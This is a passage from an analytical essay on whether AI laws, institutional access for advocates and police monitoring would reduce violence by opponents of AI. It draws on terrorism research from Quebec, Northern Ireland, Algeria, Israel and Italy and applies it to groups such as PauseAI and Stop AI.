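The number of extra attacks would probably be small, even if a setback did make violence more likely. Suppose that 10 million people strongly support restraints on AI, and each has a one-in-10-million chance of carrying out an attack in a given year. The expected number of attacks is one a year. Now suppose Congress votes down a major AI bill and the rate rises by 20 percent for six months. The expected number of extra attacks is

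1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

These numbers are all invented. The next table shows how likely different numbers of attacks would be if they happened independently of one another.

| Attacks in the year | Ordinary year | Year with the defeat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 33% |
| One | 37% | 37% |
| Two or more | 26% | 30% |

An extra 0.1 attacks means one more attack for every ten such defeats. That attack matters a great deal to its victim and to the peaceful campaigners whose cause it discredits. But nobody could see the increase in the data, because a year with the defeat still has a one-in-three chance of no attacks, and an ordinary year has a one-in-four chance of at least two. A researcher would need records of about 860 six-month periods after defeats, and as many ordinary periods, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the increase.

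The count therefore can't show that a failed bill caused an attack, or that it had no effect. Evidence about a particular attacker, such as private messages written before and after the vote, would be more useful.

The increase could also be canceled out by people leaving the movement. If the defeat leads 2 million of the 10 million supporters to leave, and the rate among the rest rises by 20 percent, the expected number is 0.96 attacks a year, slightly fewer than before. This assumes that those who leave were as likely as anyone else to attack. If they were all moderates who would never have hurt anyone, their leaving would not prevent any attacks.

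### Should governments pass AI laws to prevent violence?

Some people argue that governments should regulate AI partly to prevent attacks. Abrams writes that policymakers must respond to public concerns to avert violence, and that state moratoriums on data centers "may release some of the pressure driving anti-tech violence." She also wants the government to separate itself from technology executives in the long term. She thinks police should watch for signs of violent intent rather than broadly surveil AI's critics, which could confirm the critics' suspicions and make matters worse.

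Evidence from other conflicts gives this argument some support. For example, attacks fell when governments ended active discrimination against ethnic groups with a history of terrorism. New laws could also show frightened people that lawful politics works before they lose faith in it, which is probably easier than winning them back. If legislators already have good reasons to restrain AI, less violence would be an added benefit.

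Preventing violence is a weak main reason to pass a law, though. If a law cut the rate in the example above by 20 percent for a year, it would prevent 0.2 attacks. Almost any law that changed how an entire industry works would have other effects that mattered far more. The law also might not satisfy the people most likely to attack. A requirement to publish safety plans does little for someone who wants a worldwide halt, and nothing for an anarchist who rejects the state. Laws can also anger the people who lose out under them, as when racists in the American South responded to integration with violence.

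A more serious objection is that acting on this argument could reward violence. If legislators ignore years of petitions and then pass a bill a month after someone firebombs an executive's home, other people, including those with causes unrelated to AI, will conclude that firebombs work. Earlier evidence suggests that violence can appeal to people who think it is effective, even when other methods also work. A concession to attackers could therefore do more harm than a closed channel.

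The argument can also sound like a threat. A terrorism researcher who says "Pass this bill or someone will get hurt" may be making a sincere prediction, but the same words sound like blackmail from a group that wants the bill, even if the group has always opposed violence. Opponents can also use the argument to treat everyone who supports the bill as a potential attacker, and some legislators would vote no to avoid seeming to give in.

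Legislators can avoid most of these problems by asking whether they would pass an AI law if nobody had ever attacked anyone over AI. If they would, they don't need the argument about violence, and an attack gives them no reason to drop the law. Withdrawing a good bill to avoid rewarding an attacker would still let the attacker decide policy, and it would punish the peaceful supporters who had done most of the work. It would also give someone who hated the bill a reason to stage an attack in its name. If legislators would not otherwise pass the law, preventing perhaps one attack every five years is a poor reason to change their minds.

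Under this test, legislators can still consider the risk of violence when they decide how to handle a bill. They can hold a recorded vote instead of letting the bill lapse without one, explain why they rejected it and say when they will consider the subject again. They can also stop officials from regulating companies in which those officials own shares. These steps don't give an attacker the policy he wanted, and citizens are entitled to them whether or not anyone is dangerous.

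## Does giving advocates access to institutions protect against violence?

People who recommend access as a protection against violence often mean more than a recorded vote and a clear explanation, which show the losing side that legislators heard its case. Access seems to help most when it brings a whole community or an organized group into politics with a realistic chance of winning something. There is much less evidence that it restrains people who act alone, as the man accused of attacking Sam Altman's home apparently did.

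People use "access" to mean four different things: a hearing, fair treatment, a share in the decision and an occasional win. Suppose again that residents want limits on data centers. They get a hearing if the council lets them speak. They get fair treatment if the council gives them the same time and documents as the company and explains its reasons honestly. They have a share in the decision if one of them sits on the planning board with a vote, and they win if the council adopts some of the limits. The council can listen to residents for years without changing anything, or adopt limits without ever meeting the residents who wanted them.

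### Hearings and fair treatment

People care about how authorities treat them as well as about what they get. In the 1980s the psychologist Tom Tyler interviewed Chicago residents about their dealings with the police and courts. Those who thought the authorities had treated them fairly saw those authorities as more legitimate, even after an unfavorable result, and people who saw the authorities as legitimate were more likely to say they obeyed the law. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, students thought a procedure was fairer if they could give an opinion, even when they knew the decision had already been made, though the effect was larger when they gave it before the decision.

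Hearings can backfire, even though these results seem to support them as an easy way to protect against violence. Some experiments have found a "frustration effect," in which people who had a say were more dissatisfied with a bad outcome than people who had none, particularly when others told them the outcome was unfair. A campaigner who testifies three times and then reads that a company's lawyers wrote the bill may be angrier than one who never testified.

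Tyler asked about everyday laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting. Nobody has shown that a fair hearing would influence someone who is thinking about killing an executive. The nearest evidence is the pooled survey research described earlier, in which perceived injustice predicted willingness to use violence better than a lack of political influence predicted approval of it.

### Quebec

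Quebec is the usual example of a movement that turned from violence to elections. The Front de libération du Québec (FLQ) began bombing in 1963 to win independence from Canada. In October 1970 its members kidnapped a British diplomat and a provincial minister, Pierre Laporte, and killed Laporte. The group faded away over the next two years. The Parti Québécois, a lawful separatist party founded in 1968, won the provincial election of 1976 and held a referendum on sovereignty in 1980, which it lost.

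*T-Test for Terrorism* (Qvortrup 2014) cites research by Lee Dutter suggesting that the risk of violence subsided once Quebecers saw a party as their legitimate political voice. The dates fit this reasonably well, but they don't fit the idea that separatists needed to win, because the FLQ faded several years before the Parti Québécois took office. The party also won very few seats for its votes, taking seven of 108 seats with 23 percent of the vote in 1970 and six of 110 with 30 percent in 1973. Having a hearing and growing support, even with hardly any share in decisions, may have been enough to persuade some militants to give up violence. Pierre Vallières, the FLQ's best-known writer, renounced terrorism in 1971 and urged FLQ supporters to back the party.

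The Canadian government had also sent in troops and suspended civil liberties, and police arrested about 500 people, most of whom were never charged. Laporte's murder disgusted many Quebecers who wanted independence. Any of these could have ended a small group without help from the party, and we can't tell from one province which mattered most.

### Proportional representation in Northern Ireland and Algeria

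Qvortrup compares attacks before and after two governments introduced proportional representation. In Northern Ireland, attacks fell from an average of 122 per year before the 1998 Good Friday Agreement to 30 after it. In Algeria, which changed its system in 1997, the average fell from 203 to 59. Both declines were statistically significant, and Qvortrup concludes that proportional representation "played a necessary role" in reducing terrorism.

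The method can't support that conclusion. A paired t-test matches each year before the reform with a year after it and checks whether the average difference is larger than chance would produce. Suppose attacks fall steadily by ten a year for 16 years, from 160 to 10, for reasons unrelated to voting. A reform with no effect, introduced halfway through, would appear to have cut attacks by 80 a year. The test also can't separate the effect of a new voting system from that of anything else that changed at about the same time.

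Much else changed in Northern Ireland. The IRA and the loyalist paramilitaries had declared ceasefires before the agreement, which also provided for power-sharing and the release of prisoners. Northern Ireland had already used proportional representation to elect assemblies in 1973 and 1982. Sinn Féin, the party closest to the IRA, won five seats in 1982 but refused to take them, and the IRA's campaign continued into the 1990s.

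Algeria fits the theory even less well, because its old electoral system had not kept Islamists out of parliament. In the first round of the 1991 election, the Islamic Salvation Front won 47 percent of the vote and 188 of the 231 seats decided. The army then forced the cancellation of the second round and banned the party. Algeria later adopted proportional representation to stop any party from winning a majority, and the Front remained banned. Its armed wing declared a truce in 1997, and an amnesty followed in 1999.

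The start of the Algerian civil war is much better evidence for the blocked-channel explanation than its end. A party that was about to win an election suddenly lost its lawful route to power, and by the end of 1994 the conflict had killed 30,000 people.

### Aid for courts, elections and civic groups

Foreign donors sometimes fund better access to institutions, for example by supporting election administration, courts or civic groups. Savun and Tirone (2018), in *Foreign Aid as a Counterterrorism Tool*, argue that earlier studies were pessimistic about aid because they looked only at economic aid. They reasoned that aid for governance and civil society could reduce participation in terrorism and support for it by changing a country's political conditions. Among countries eligible for aid from 1997 to 2010, they found that those receiving more of this aid had fewer domestic terrorist attacks,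 but only where there was no civil conflict.

Evidence about aid is useful because a government can decide to give aid, whereas it can't change a country's history of democracy. But donors may prefer countries whose governments are already reforming, which could make the aid look more effective than it is. The aid also supports several kinds of access, such as fairer courts and better-funded campaign groups. Either might reduce terrorism, but total spending doesn't show which one did. The results also come from countries that are building basic institutions, so they are weak evidence about California, where advocates already have courts and campaign groups.

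### Terrorist groups that joined politics

*How Terrorist Groups End* (Jones and Libicki 2008) examines 648 groups that existed between 1968 and 2006. Of the groups that ended, 43 percent did so by joining the political process, while police and intelligence agencies broke up 40 percent. Another 10 percent ended because they won, and military force defeated 7 percent.

These percentages leave out 136 groups that splintered, because their members continued to use terrorism elsewhere. Counting the splintered groups, politics ended 28 percent of the 404 groups that disappeared. Another 244 groups were still active in 2006.

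"Joining the political process" also covers very different events. In Colombia, the M-19 movement negotiated a settlement in 1989, became a party and helped draw up a new constitution, so its members gained a real share in decisions. *How Terrorist Groups End* puts M-19 in the same category as Gracchus Babeuf, a small French group that carried out attacks in 1990 and 1991 over the first Gulf War and then stopped. Gracchus Babeuf's members could vote and march the whole time, so new access doesn't explain why they gave up violence. Jones and Libicki acknowledge that arrests and fear of arrest can also push a group toward politics.

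Most of the groups that ended through politics wanted a change of policy, territory or government, rather than a social revolution or a new empire. The explanation of why this matters is inconsistent, because one passage describes narrow goals as harder for terrorists to achieve and another describes broad goals that way. A simpler explanation is that governments can compromise more easily on a policy than on their own existence.

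A demand to publish AI safety plans is easy to compromise on. A demand for a worldwide halt to AI development is also about policy, but compromise is harder because someone who thinks any one company could end the world gains little from a deal that stops half of the companies.

### Conciliation in Israel

Most theories of deterrence concentrate on making violence more costly. Dugan and Chenoweth (2012), in *Moving Beyond Deterrence*, argue that governments should also make it more worthwhile to abstain. They write the expected value of abstaining as

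q × U(x + G) + (1 − q) × U(x)

Here *x* is a person's present situation, *G* is the reward for abstaining, *q* is the chance that the government delivers it, and *U* is how much the person values the result. As an invented example, suppose the present situation is worth 10, the reward would add 20, and violence seems to be worth 15. If people think the government has an even chance of keeping its promise, abstaining is worth 20 and they abstain. If they think the chance is one in ten, abstaining is worth only 12 and they choose violence. The promise's effect depends on how likely people think the government is to keep it, which is one reason token access may do little good.

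To test the argument, Dugan and Chenoweth used news reports to code Israel's actions toward Palestinians from 1987 to 2004, then compared each month's actions with the number of Palestinian attacks the next month. Conciliatory actions included praising Palestinians, agreeing to talks, lifting curfews and handing over towns. Repressive actions included arrests, demolitions and missile strikes. In an average month, Israel took about 18 repressive actions and eight conciliatory ones, and Palestinians carried out about six attacks.

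Over the whole period, attacks rose with the number of conciliatory acts up to about eight a month and fell beyond that. The published coefficients, which are rounded, imply that attacks were 21 percent higher after a month with eight conciliatory acts than after a month with none, the same after a month with 16, and 21 percent lower after a month with 20. Israel exceeded eight acts in 38 percent of months. If the pattern is causal, a few small gestures could be worse than none, although the initial rise was not statistically significant.

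The clearest result comes from the Second Intifada, the Palestinian uprising that began in 2000. During the uprising, more conciliation was followed by fewer attacks, with no initial rise, and more repression was followed by more attacks. Repression didn't reduce attacks in any of the three periods Dugan and Chenoweth examined.

Alimi and Maney (2022), in *Rethinking Moving beyond Deterrence*, repeated part of the analysis for the First Intifada, using mainly declassified Israeli security records, and found no support for the effect of conciliation. They argue that news reports make governments look more conciliatory than they are, because governments publicize their concessions and hide their repression. This is a serious problem for the original data, but Alimi and Maney covered only 1987 to 1992, so they did not test the stronger finding for the Second Intifada.

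In the original study, the effect came from conciliation toward Palestinians in general rather than toward particular suspects or militants. Dugan and Chenoweth think this is because terrorist groups depend on a wider community for money, recruits and approval. The Armenian group ASALA, for example, quickly reduced its attacks after it lost the support of Armenians abroad. Someone who plans an attack alone needs no recruits and little money, so a community that turns against violence has fewer ways to stop them.

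### When the moderates leave

Access can also make a movement's remaining members more dangerous for a time, as seems to have happened in the Basque Country after most nationalists entered lawful politics. Officials prefer to deal with moderates, who stop protesting once they get a meeting or a partial reform.

Italy followed a similar pattern after the mass protests of the late 1960s. In *Unwanted Children* (1986), della Porta and Tarrow argue that the most serious violence came as mass protest declined. Unions and parties took up many of the protesters' demands, most people stopped protesting, and small groups competed for those who remained. According to *A Turn to Violence*, research generally finds that violence is more likely as a wave of protest declines, when participation and the prospect of progress both shrink.

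In Italy, the members who stayed behind when the moderates left may already have been violent. *Competitive escalation during protest cycles* describes militants who learned to use violence in open protest before they joined underground groups. One had already burned the cars of several bosses at the Pirelli factory where he worked. This suggests that access to institutions does more good early, before people have become used to violence.

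Access can therefore divide a movement with little change in the total number of attacks. In an invented example, 90,000 moderates each have a one-in-100,000 chance of carrying out an attack in a year, and 10,000 hard-liners each have a one-in-10,000 chance. The expected number of attacks is 1.9. If access halves the moderates' rate but isolation raises the hard-liners' rate by half, the expected number is 1.95. If the hard-liners' rate rose by less than 45%, the expected number would fall.

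Onursal and Hobbs found that moderates restrain radicals when there are enough moderates in the same protest, which is a reason to expect some reaction among radicals if moderates leave protest for lobbying. The restraint could continue if moderates who lobby keep meeting and arguing with the people who distrust lobbying.

### Who has access to AI policy

American AI safety advocates have had a good deal of access to government, though much of it goes to people with professional credentials. The Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm co-sponsored SB 1047 in California, where outside groups can formally sponsor bills. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, appointed the prominent alignment researcher Paul Christiano as its head of AI safety. Its British counterpart has recruited from the same field.

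Groups with more radical demands also get meetings. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, was traveling to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with members of Congress when Altman's home was attacked. Elmore called this work "democratic change through democratic means."

AI companies have also consulted the public. In 2023 Anthropic asked about 1,000 Americans what principles its chatbot should follow, and OpenAI funded ten experiments in public consultation. Both efforts dealt with how AI models should behave, not whether companies should build more powerful ones, so a person who wants development to stop could answer every question without getting to say so.

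| Form of access | What safety advocates have had | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| A hearing | Meetings with legislators, comments on draft bills | A voice for people who belong to no group |
| Fair treatment | Public hearings on state bills | Published rules for the White House's model reviews |
| A share in the decision | Co-sponsored bills, jobs at government institutes | Much of a role for supporters of a halt |
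| A win | Safety laws in three states | A federal law or a treaty |

People who live near proposed data centers can speak at council meetings and vote against council members, but few will ever meet anyone at CAISI. The Soufan Center's *Violent Threats and Data Center Resistance Accelerate* (2026) found that people posting against AI online often complained that officials were indifferent and that decisions were undemocratic. In Spain's Aragon region, where American companies are building data centers, people seem angrier with elected officials than with the companies. Social media posts overrepresent angry people, so they don't show how common these feelings are, but they do suggest that a meeting between a senator and a safety researcher would leave many opponents of AI feeling as unheard as before.

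### Rules against violence

Campaign groups decide who can use the access they have won, and PauseAI is strict about this. It prohibits violence and rejects any protest that breaks the law. Elmore told Goldman that the group vets its volunteers and tightly controls its message. She said she kicked Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, the two founders of Stop AI, out of PauseAI after they pushed for unlawful civil disobedience.

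Stop AI breaks the law in its protests but also forbids violence. It says that when Daniel Moreno-Gama asked on its public forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, someone firmly said yes and he stopped posting there. Elmore, of PauseAI, said Moreno-Gama had used a public, worldwide server separate from her organization's own channels and had gone no further in its process for new volunteers.

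These rules protect the groups. A member of Congress is unlikely to meet an organization that tolerates threats, and one violent volunteer could discredit thousands of peaceful ones. The rules also tell newcomers plainly that other people who share their fears reject violence. But excluding someone doesn't make them less dangerous. Moreno-Gama learned that he could not discuss violence on the forum, and its members lost any chance to argue with him or notice a change. Kirchner went from PauseAI to a smaller and more confrontational group, and then, after an alleged assault, to no group at all. Callers told police that he was threatening to murder people at OpenAI's offices. (He was still missing in April 2026, and nobody has linked him to an attack.)

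His path shows on a small scale what can happen when a movement's moderates and radicals separate. PauseAI could hardly have kept organizers who wanted to break the law, and Stop AI had good reason to expel a man accused of assaulting a colleague. Stop AI then warned the police, which is probably the most useful thing a group can do for public safety once it decides to expel someone. In less serious cases, such as a frightened 19-year-old who asks an alarming question, a private conversation might do more good than a ban, if someone responsible is willing to have it.

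Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks nonviolent organizing matters more after an attack because it gives people "something other than violence to do." Nirit Weiss-Blatt, the critic of AI warnings mentioned earlier, believes such groups do more harm than good because they tell young, anxious followers that extinction is near. Both could be right, since a group might give many supporters a peaceful outlet and still frighten one who never comes to a meeting. Without records of how members and non-members behave over time, nobody can say which effect is larger.

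### Monitoring lawful opposition

Abrams wants police to look for signs of violent intent instead of conducting broad surveillance, which could confirm the suspicions of AI's critics. She also wants police to apply the law equally, regardless of party. The Justice Department has argued that Elon Musk's company xAI is "vital" to national security efforts, which has already given critics a reason to suspect that the government works for the technology companies.

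One argument for monitoring is that threats are increasing. The Soufan Center reports a rise in direct threats against executives, companies and policymakers, with some of the most threatening language concerning local decisions on data centers. It cites the researcher Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who expects attackers to turn toward less protected people, such as local officials, as executives improve their security. A councilman can't hire bodyguards and may need the police to detect threats against him. Intelligence work can also prevent attacks. The FBI said in June 2026 that it had disrupted a plot against a UFC fight planned for the White House. One suspect had allegedly been in contact with a group whose many grievances included data centers' use of water.

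These arguments justify looking for threats, but they don't justify watching everyone who opposes a data center. By the end of 2025 there were hundreds of local opposition groups in 42 states. Suppose 400 groups have 50 members each, and one of these 20,000 people is planning an attack. If 200 of them, including the attacker, have written that they want to hurt someone, police can investigate only those 200. In one real case, Moreno-Gama had asked about violence on a public forum months before the attack. A search for violent language might have found him, but a list of people who attended council meetings in Texas probably wouldn't have.

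Narrow monitoring would miss attackers who never say what they plan. Most people who write something violent online are venting or joking, so police would need to follow up without treating a bad joke as a plot.

Research on repression gives some support to Abrams's warning. Della Porta (2014), in *On Violence and Repression*, compares how very different kinds of political violence began and finds that repression often escalates violence rather than controlling it. But much depends on what the police do, and the repression in such studies, like that in Israel, is usually far harsher than an officer taking notes at a public meeting. A police file is more likely to keep a nervous resident at home than to turn him into a terrorist. That is still a loss, because a measure meant to prevent violence has kept him from being heard.

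### Would access reach the people most likely to attack?

Access would probably help most in disputes over data centers. The residents know which council will decide, their demands leave room for compromise, and they can win within months. A fair hearing and a binding local vote would give most of them what they want. These steps would not stop every threat, and the Soufan Center warns that local elections could become a "pressure cooker" for violence against candidates who support data centers. But neighbors who think the process was fair may be less willing to excuse a shooting and quicker to report someone who talks about one.

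More meetings between advocates and officials would probably do little directly to prevent violence by people who fear extinction. Moreno-Gama could already have joined a local chapter or written to Congress. PauseAI US, a separate organization from the one whose server he had joined, was about to lobby there when the attack took place. He seems to have lacked ties to people doing these things more than he lacked permission to do them. Access could still help indirectly if it lets advocates report progress. Fewer newcomers would then conclude that nobody is listening, and those who join a chapter would meet people who expect lawful work to succeed. The progress would have to be real, because anyone who follows AI policy closely enough to be frightened by it will probably notice if the meetings achieve nothing.

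Anarchists who sabotage data centers are the hardest to reach, because they don't want a seat on a government committee and would distrust anyone who took one. Policing is a more realistic protection against them. Access might still affect how much sympathy the saboteurs get from people with more limited complaints, such as opponents of military AI. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, made a similar argument to Goldman about the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in the early 19th century. He said the Luddites objected to the uncontrolled introduction of machinery rather than to technology itself, and turned to violence after nobody listened. He advises engaging with AI's critics rather than dismissing them as technophobes.
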